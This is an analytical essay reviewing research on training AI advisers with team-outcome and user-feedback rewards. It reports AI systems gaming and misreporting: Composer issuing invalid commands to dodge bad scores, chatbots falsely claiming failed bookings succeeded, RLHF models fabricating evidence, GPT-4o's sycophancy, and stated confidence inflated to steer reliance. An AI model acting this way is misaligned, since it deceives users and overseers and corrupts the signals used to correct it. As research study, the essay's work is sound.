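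People can also discover the distortion themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right over 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. The AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. People with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about the same as people whose AI was not overconfident (86%). The share of wrong answers they believed fell from 62% to 19%.

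This suggests that both the benefit and the harm of inflation would shrink as people learned to discount it. But the learning was unusually easy because feedback was immediate and the AI gave clearly different confidence scores to most right and wrong answers. Doctors and loan officers may wait months to find out whether advice was right. And if every recommendation came with the same high confidence, as in the further painting experiment, people could learn to trust the adviser less overall but not to tell which of its advice was weaker.

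Inflating an AI's stated confidence may also affect how people judge their own work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. A team score that covers only decisions made with the AI would not count any mistakes people later make alone because they have become overconfident.

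### Steering without overstating confidence

The case for steering reliance doesn't depend on exaggeration. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that ordinary calibrated confidence can be a poor guide even for a rational person when that person knows something the system doesn't.

Suppose a system's advice at 70% confidence is right 50% of the time when a doctor feels sure of their own diagnosis, and 90% of the time when the doctor feels unsure. If the two situations are equally common, 70% is correct on average but misleading in both. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the system's confidence separately for each level of the person's own confidence. They prove that the best policy can then be a simple one, in which the person never trusts advice less because its stated confidence is higher. *Human-AI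 Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) uses this theory to explain why calibrated scores did not help people more in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The theory probably doesn't fully explain the result, since people also did well with a constant display that gave no information about which advice to trust.

Steering can also respond to how much a person trusts the system. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI. Participants reported their trust from 0 to 10 after each question. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

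Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When the person and the AI initially disagreed, supporting reasons improved accuracy by 10–19% at low trust, and opposing reasons improved it by 8–20% at high trust. Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors less accurate. In a separate test with laypeople, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra work, did not help people with low trust. A ten-second pause to consider the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust.

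These results are the best support for the view that an adviser should sometimes steer reliance, because the successful methods raised it in some cases and lowered it in others by giving people reasons or time to think. But Srinivasan and Thomason wrote the rules by hand. A system trained on team results might learn similar methods, or it might learn to sound confident because that works better. Their rules also required people to report their trust, because estimates from behaviour were not accurate enough.

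Some kinds of AI help raise people's accuracy without clearly reducing it when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a method called "top-2 assistance" raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, people's accuracy was 5.3 points higher, but the change was not statistically significant. Separate results like these are needed to show that a method improves average accuracy without misleading people. The test covered only 122 questions, chosen because they were hard.

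Other proposals steer how people see themselves. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve team performance by up to about 50%. This is an upper limit because it assumes the adjustments succeed.

Explanations can steer people even when they don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied explanations that score how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age or occupation, counted towards the AI's recommendation. They trained a behaviour model on people's responses to such scores and used it to search, starting from random numbers, for scores that would lead people to a chosen decision. The scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but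 they didn't have to match how the AI had reached it.

People became more accurate in three of four tasks (predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text) when Li and Yin chose decisions using a method that combined human and AI judgments to be more accurate than either. People's decisions became less fair in the same three tasks when the chosen decisions discriminated by sex, race or political leaning. In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as ordinary ones, so a developer could not have told from those ratings whether the explanations were helping people or misleading them.

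## The view that the fault lies in stand-ins for the team's outcome

Training a system on people's ratings of Li and Yin's altered explanations would not have favored helpful explanations over misleading ones. On the third view of team training, the danger comes from scoring stand-ins such as these ratings or a user's belief that a task has succeeded, and scoring the real result of a decision is largely safe. The Fico collapse also fits this view, since training raised utility as calculated by a formula while utility from actual outcomes fell.

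Acceptance is the simplest stand-in. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an acceptance reward for Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and earns nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

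0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion whenever p is above 25%. But p is the chance that the programmer will accept the suggestion, which may differ from the chance that it is right.

Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 60 right and 40 wrong. One version presents the advice plainly, and another presents the same advice more persuasively. The outcome score below is 1 for accepting right advice, −1 for accepting wrong advice and 0.5 for solving the task alone, as in the main accept-or-solve example.

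| Presentation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 35 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 54 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 59 | 32 |

Each extra acceptance adds 1 to the acceptance score, whether the advice is right or wrong. The outcome score falls by almost half because it penalises the extra wrong advice that people accept.

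Unlike the earlier formula for team accuracy, an acceptance score rewards more reliance even when the system is less accurate than the person. It rewards better advice only to the extent that people can tell it's better. Acceptance should therefore work best as a training signal where people can check advice quickly.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

A programmer can often see at a glance whether a short suggested edit is the one they wanted. Cursor records which of Tab's suggestions users accept and retrains the model on that data, in rounds of about two hours. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together these changes nearly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing. The model seems to have learned mainly to leave out suggestions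 that people would have rejected. This looks more like better judgment about when to interrupt than persuasion, although the figures don't measure how much of the accepted code was correct.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe basing rewards on what users do next and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence of useful work than one a user has just accepted, though it can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

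Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

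Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes this kind of gaming more likely but also easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and will object. They add that if a reward truly captured what users want, raising it would by definition improve the model. This is close to the third view. But both failures arose where there was no outcome to score, because Cursor had discarded the example in the first case and Composer had written no code in the second. A developer who scores outcomes still has to decide how to treat such cases, and a bad decision rewards the system for producing more of them. In the second case, the system gained by handing work back to the person, much as the Fico model did.

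### Ratings in chatbots

Chatbot answers are usually harder to check than suggested edits, and most offer nothing to accept or reject. Developers often use ratings instead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

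OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several changes were made at once and OpenAI called its account an early assessment, the case does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

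Like the reward, the checks before release relied heavily on whether users liked the model. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. A developer who trains on a stand-in and then checks the result with the same stand-in is likely to see an improvement whether or not the team's outcome has improved.

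Meta tested a similar signal more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when people would leave a heart reaction on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

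The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Both versions scored lower than the original on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When Han and colleagues optimized too hard for the signal, the chatbot began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a plausible way to get hearts, since people often use them to end a conversation warmly. The heart predictor also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely react well to being refused.

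Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of real hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Neither finding shows that a heart marks a useful answer, or that it would still do so once a system had learned to get more hearts.

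Another team working on a live chatbot decided against training on such signals directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that predictions of thumbs-up ratings and of whether the user would continue the conversation agreed closely with the team's main measure of quality. But users often rated the final answer and not the clarifying question before it, which biased the thumbs-up predictions towards long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, which biased the predictions towards flattery. The team used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

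Cursor's reward produced too many clarifying questions, while this one would have produced too few. In both cases the incentive came from when the developer recorded feedback and had little to do with whether the user's request was unclear.

### Experiments on misleading evaluators and users

Live products change in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a stand-in. Researchers tried to do so in two 2024 experiments, using language models that were small for the time.

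*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's answers more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict how people would judge the answers, and training then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

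The reading task had two versions of the reward, one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because the students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and training reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers that people judged correct |
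|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The reading model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests people tended to write. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so reduced effort does not explain the result.

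Wen and colleagues then trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. Taken at face value, this directly supports the third view, since the tasks stayed the same and only the reward changed.

A later re-examination casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Because the language model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was almost nothing to reward except a convincing argument. In their rerun, the trained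 model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them in full, and had it reason before answering. They tested only the reward based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer setup but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. But even with the shortened passages, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text cannot be the whole reason the original model learned to game its reward.

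Wen and colleagues answered that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check long documents either. That is a fair point, but their paper did not mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so the corrected model's wrong answers might still have become more convincing. The programming results have a milder problem. The code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

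The correction makes the third view more precise. The reward in the repaired experiment was still a stand-in learned from people's preferences, but training on it produced a much more accurate model. Success seems to depend on whether the judge has enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones and whether the system can find the right ones.

In the other 2024 experiment, the judge could not see everything the system did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Over a few rounds of training,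 the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to change the subject to the weather at the destination. A score based on whether the booking had been made would not have rewarded the false claim.

In another setting, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. When only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average ratings and standard tests for sycophancy would reveal little of this behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of making one instead.

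All the users were simulated, and they gave the ratings the researchers had prompted them to give. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a weakness in ratings, even a rare one, but not how common such weaknesses are among real users.

The more recent *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar effects on what models write. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These are measures of language, so they don't show how often people made worse decisions as a result.

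Ratings from users may be riskier than ratings from paid evaluators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about its evaluator but learns a great deal about a user from their conversation. Discussing the GPT-4o update, the newsletter Interconnects similarly suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people; their doubts concern only standard RLHF with hired evaluators.

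### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

One way to make a rating more accurate is to ask for it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. An adviser can therefore earn a higher rating by raising the user's hopes.

Their main test used a shopping assistant. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three options or nothing. Only the assistant can see the full specifications. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the feature scores −1. Buying something with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

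Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the assistant says so, the user buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely says the cheapest one has 8K, the user buys it expecting a score of 1 but gets −1. A user who rates the assistant on the spot will favour the lie because they still expect the higher score, but one who rates it after seeing the television will favour the truth because they know the result.

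Liang and colleagues simulated purchases instead of waiting for real ones. One language model played the user, chose what to buy, was told whether the product met the requirement and then rated the assistant. The researchers argue that the simulated consequences need not be perfectly accurate, because the assistant's words do not affect them and so it gains nothing by creating false hopes. The user's choice still depends on the assistant's advice, so the assistant still has an incentive to influence how much the user relies on it, but mainly in ways that lead to choices that turn out well in the simulation.

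In simulated tests, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while real utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. Liang and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people each used one of the two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
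| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two assistants, even though people who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer comparing the assistants by ratings at the end of the chat, as OpenAI did with its update, would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

This is better evidence for the third view than the reading experiment, because real people made the choices and the outcome was unambiguous. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave participants their requirements, a few set questions to choose from and answers written in advance. Whether a purchase was good depended on one fact, which participants learned within minutes. Liang and colleagues say that decisions with several stages and long-term effects would need more elaborate simulations.

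People who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so they would not have found out if an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. This kind of hindsight exposes bad advice that people followed, but it can miss good advice that they rejected or that the system never gave.

### Whether developers can score the real outcome

The third view is useful in practice only if developers can measure real outcomes. They can on benchmarks and on written exercises like those in the kidney trial, because someone has already established the right answers. Elsewhere, as Wen and colleagues note, the right answers usually have to come from experts working without time limits, which costs too much for large-scale training.

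Outcomes also arrive late outside medicine and lending. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback rarer, though more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Han and colleagues found that even a modest long-term signal, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be hard to predict from individual answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tries to address this by predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. If training starts to exploit one of these signals, developers can see which one and penalise it. That should make gaming easier to spot, but the signals are still stand-ins for the outcome.

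Some outcomes are never observed. A lender who turns down an applicant doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid, and a doctor who rejects a suggested treatment doesn't see what it would have done. In the accept-or-solve model, a developer can calculate the scores for both accepting and solving in every case, but real records cover only the choice the person made. They can show that a decision went badly, but not that the other choice would have gone better. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as randomly withholding advice in some cases, which may be unacceptable where mistakes are serious.

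When there is no outside measure, the user often has to judge the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of real conversations that had the potential to disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, their value judgments or their actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if the conversation had distorted the person's actions or value judgments, but above average if it had distorted their beliefs about reality. This is probably because people can come to regret something they did, but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with the regretted actions but might not help with the false beliefs.

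This limits what developers can achieve by moving from short-term to long-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later that year, OpenAI said it aimed to measure long-term usefulness in the real world, not only whether people liked an answer in the moment. Usefulness is the better target, since satisfaction is still the user's own judgment even when it is measured later.

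Simulating consequences avoids waiting for real ones and depending on the user's memory, but it requires trusting the simulator. The argument that errors in the simulation do not reward false hopes seems sound, but they can still reward bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures insomnia, the simulated user will report sleeping better, and the assistant will score well for recommending the supplement.

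A full record of real outcomes would remove these problems but would not make every team score safe. Even if the developer checks every decision against the truth, a system that wins trust by copying people's mistakes can still score higher than a truthful one, as in the earlier example with few confident cases.

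## When misleading a teammate improves a shared result

A defender of team scores can appeal to a classic theorem of decision theory, which holds that free information never makes a single rational decision maker worse off on average. This is true because they can always ignore the information and choose as before, so their best choice with it is at least as good as their best choice without it.

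For example, suppose an AI system's advice is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is always right. In the main accept-or-solve example, the person solves every case and the team earns 0.5. Now suppose the system can show which half of its advice is right 90% of the time and which half only 50%. The person accepts the first half, earning 0.8, and solves the rest, earning 0.5. The team then averages 0.65, which is 0.15 more than if the system hid the difference.

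Under the theorem, a system that shares a person's goal gains nothing by distorting what the person knows. The theorem assumes that the person understands the information, knows their own ability, always picks the best option and takes in the information without effort. It also assumes a single decision maker, whereas an adviser may know things that the person doesn't. When one of these assumptions fails, distortion can improve the team's result.

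The distortion may be an omission, such as leaving out an available option. It may also be a simplification, which is true but less detailed, or a false statement, such as a confidence score that is too high.

### Overstating confidence to people who overrate themselves

Suppose the system reports 80% confidence in the 70% advice, which is enough to make the person accept it. Accepting earns 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 on average. Whether this is an improvement depends on the person's actual accuracy. Bansal and colleagues assume that people know their own accuracy, but the second person in this table misjudges theirs.

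| Person's accuracy alone | Accuracy they believe they have | Honest label (70%) | Overstated label (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Solves, team earns 0.5 | Accepts, team earns 0.4 |
| 80% | 100% | Solves, team earns 0.1 | Accepts, team earns 0.4 |

The second person solves the task because they apply a threshold of 75%, when the right threshold for someone of their ability is 55%. Overstating the advice's confidence raises the score whenever its true confidence falls between the two thresholds. The thresholds differ by the amount the person overrates themselves, here 20 percentage points. Understating the confidence can help when a person underrates themselves. Someone who is always right but believes they are right 80% of the time will accept the 70% advice when they should solve the task, so understating the confidence would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.5.

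A developer usually has to choose one way of showing confidence to many users. If a share q of them overrate themselves as in the table and the rest judge themselves correctly, overstatement changes the average score by 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), so the average rises when q is above a quarter. The average score could therefore be higher with the false label even if it made most users do worse.

Telling the second person how accurate they really are would work just as well. They would lower their threshold to 55% and accept the advice with its accurate label, and the team would earn the same 0.4. Since both methods produce the same score, a system trained on it might learn either one. Overstating confidence is probably easier to learn, because the system doesn't have to measure each person's skill or persuade them that they are worse than they think.

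### Interference by an assistant that shares the person's goal

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask when an assistant with exactly the same goal as a person would still keep information from them. In their model, both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the person wants. Each may also see parts of the world that the other can't.

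An action interferes with the person's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, for instance by deleting details or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the world.

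Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy (what it does in each situation) can still form calibrated beliefs from the reduced signal. The person is less certain than they could have been, but is not misled.

In their first example, the assistant withholds information. A user wants to install CUDA, a package of software tools, and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of strategies in this example involves hiding versions, even though the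 user makes the best possible choice from what they see.

This need not contradict the theorem that information never hurts, because how informative a shorter list is depends on what the user knows about the assistant. The list is less informative to a user who doesn't know why versions are missing, but a user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions can tell from it which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids it in this second sense.

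The assistant no longer needs to hide versions if it can send the user free messages. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start with any optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant interferes. They then have the assistant stop interfering and send the user everything it has seen. The user can work out what they would have seen with the interference and act as they would have then, so the team does at least as well. The same argument works without messages if the assistant sees nothing that the user can't.

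In a second example, the assistant misleads the user to learn what they want. The user first chooses between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors (CPUs) but from different manufacturers. Later, the assistant must choose for the user between a CPU machine and one built around graphics chips (GPUs). The user cares a lot about this second choice and only slightly about the manufacturer. The assistant can make one of the first two machines look like a GPU machine and learn from the user's choice which kind they prefer.

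The user loses at most 1 point on the first job because of the trick, and the right machine for the second job is worth 10. If the assistant would otherwise have to guess between two equally likely preferences, the trick gains 5 points on average. The trick would be unnecessary if the user responded optimally, for example by picking the first CPU machine to signal a preference for GPUs, but nobody would do this without agreeing on the code beforehand. Letting the user and the assistant message each other freely is a more realistic solution, because the user can then say which kind they prefer.

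Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages take time and people can misunderstand them. They add that asking about every choice would be tiresome when there are many. These are good reasons to expect some omissions and simplifications, but they are a weaker defence of false appearances. An assistant that can write to its user could label the incompatible CUDA versions, and one question about CPUs and GPUs could settle many later choices.

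### White lies in a rescue team

Limited communication is also the usual excuse for false statements between teammates. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine searching a building with one teammate after an earthquake. In one scenario, participants could send the teammate in a useful direction by falsely reporting that an area was searched and clear. In another, the teammate asked why the participant was taking an odd route. The true reason was rubble in several places, but the participant could give a shorter explanation by falsely saying that one door was blocked.

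People were sharply divided over the false report, with few in between. They were more comfortable with the lie about the door, until they learned that a human teammate would find out. They also considered a true but simplified explanation, that two parts of the building had no connection on the upper side. This wasn't how they had planned the route, but only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to the explanation. People judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so.

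These answers show what people find acceptable in an imagined emergency, but not that the lies would help a real team. Both lies also have honest substitutes of about the same length. "I'll search the upper half" would direct the teammate as well as the false report, and it would be safer, because the false report leaves an unsearched area listed as clear if the first rescuer has to turn back. The simplified explanation serves the same purpose as the lie about the door.

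*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues for white lies when the exact explanation would take a human teammate too long to process. This is a reason to say less, but it is a reason to say something false only if no short, true statement would work.

### When a summary beats the manual

Even free and perfectly clear messages don't remove the incentive if people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which identifies the better setting and how much better it is, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting.

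A perfect decision maker would earn 4 on average with either. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that the person is more likely to make a mistake when the options are closer in value. If the better setting appears to be worth u, the person picks it with probability

e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + 1).

Here β measures how strongly the person responds to differences in value, and has nothing to do with the penalty for mistakes in the accept-or-solve model. With β = 1, the average results are

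manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, the person picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, they expect a difference of 4 and pick the worse setting 1.8% of the time. The person does worse with the manual because they learn from it that some choices matter little, and in this model people choose less reliably when little is at stake. The manual's length is not a factor in this calculation.

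Everything in the summary is true, so it counts as a simplification. A false statement would score even higher. If the assistant claimed that the better setting was always worth 7, a person who believed it would choose correctly 99.9% of the time. The table shows the average result for each method, including for a more error-prone person with β = 0.5.

| What the assistant provides | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
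|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 3.709 | 3.862 |
| True summary | 3.523 | 3.928 |
| False claim that the better setting is always worth 7 | 3.883 | 3.996 |

The more error-prone person does better with the manual than with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, people who choose poorly enough never do worse with more information. They acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, since one might expect the most error-prone people to need the most simplification. At β = 0.5, the summary lowers the team's result by 0.19, nearly three times the 0.07 gain at β = 1. If a developer overestimates how reliably people choose, a summary could therefore hurt the team more than it would have helped had the estimate been right.

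The false claim does better in both columns, so a shared goal doesn't guarantee that a system will be honest. But the advantage lasts only while people believe the claim. Someone who knew that the assistant always claimed 7 would learn only which setting was better, so they would do no better than with the summary.

### Hiding products from a simulated shopper

Emmons and colleagues also measured how the reward for omission changes with what each side knows. In a simulated game, a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first rating. The assistant sees the second rating for some of the products. It can hide any product from the person, but it can't share the ratings it sees. The results are averages over 30,000 simulated rounds.

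When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice itself, even though it saw only two ratings. As the person chose more carefully, hiding products hurt the result more, because it left information the person could see unused. When the assistant saw no ratings, each extra hidden product made the result worse. The more ratings it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a point.

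For a person who always picks the best product on view, the rules of the game give the exact averages.

| Products hidden | Result if the assistant sees no ratings | Result if the assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could show the person its five ratings and the person added the two numbers for each product, the average would be about 1.48. So omission is a poor substitute for telling the person what the assistant knows, at least when the person can use that information. The study involved no real people, and Emmons and colleagues say their results still need testing with people.

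### Calibrated confidence that people cannot use

Perfectly calibrated confidence scores can still mislead someone who knows something the system doesn't, as in the earlier example from *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this can prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions. By "rational" they mean that higher confidence, whether the person's or the system's, never makes the person less willing to act.

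Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient, and treating someone who won't benefit is as bad as failing to treat someone who would. The doctor is either doubtful or hopeful about the treatment, and the system gives either a 40% or a 60% chance that it will help. All four combinations are equally common. The table shows how often the treatment actually helps in each one.

| | System's confidence is 40% | System's confidence is 60% |
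|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 60% | 30% |
| Doctor is hopeful | 20% | 90% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the stated figure. The doctor's instinct is also sound, because treatment helps more often when they feel hopeful (55%) than when they feel doubtful (45%). But the best policy is to treat doubtful cases when the system's confidence is low and leave them untreated when it is high, which is the right decision 75% of the time. If the doctor takes higher confidence as better news, the best they can do is treat only when they feel hopeful and the system gives 60%, which is right 70% of the time.

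This doesn't contradict the theorem about free information. The system still helps, because the doctor would be right only 55% of the time alone and could reach 75% by memorising the table. But nobody would guess the table from the confidence scores. If the system were calibrated separately for doubtful and hopeful doctors, its scores would be 60%, 30%, 20% and 90%, and a doctor who treated whenever the score was above 50% would follow the best policy. Separate calibration changes what the doctor does by making the score more accurate, so ordinary calibrated confidence is too low a standard for judging whether a distortion helps.

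Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence human-aligned if a positive outcome never becomes less likely as the person's confidence, the system's, or both rise. They looked for violations of this condition in about 15,000 predictions by 471 people in the US, from a public dataset covering the same four tasks as the confidence-inflation experiment. City photos had the fewest violations and were the only task in which people with advice did better than the advice alone. Scores measured how well confidence separated the two possible answers, with 50% being chance and 100% perfect. People with advice scored 84.7% on city photos, compared with 84.4% for the advice alone. On paintings, they scored 82.0%, compared with 86.7% for the advice alone. The tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

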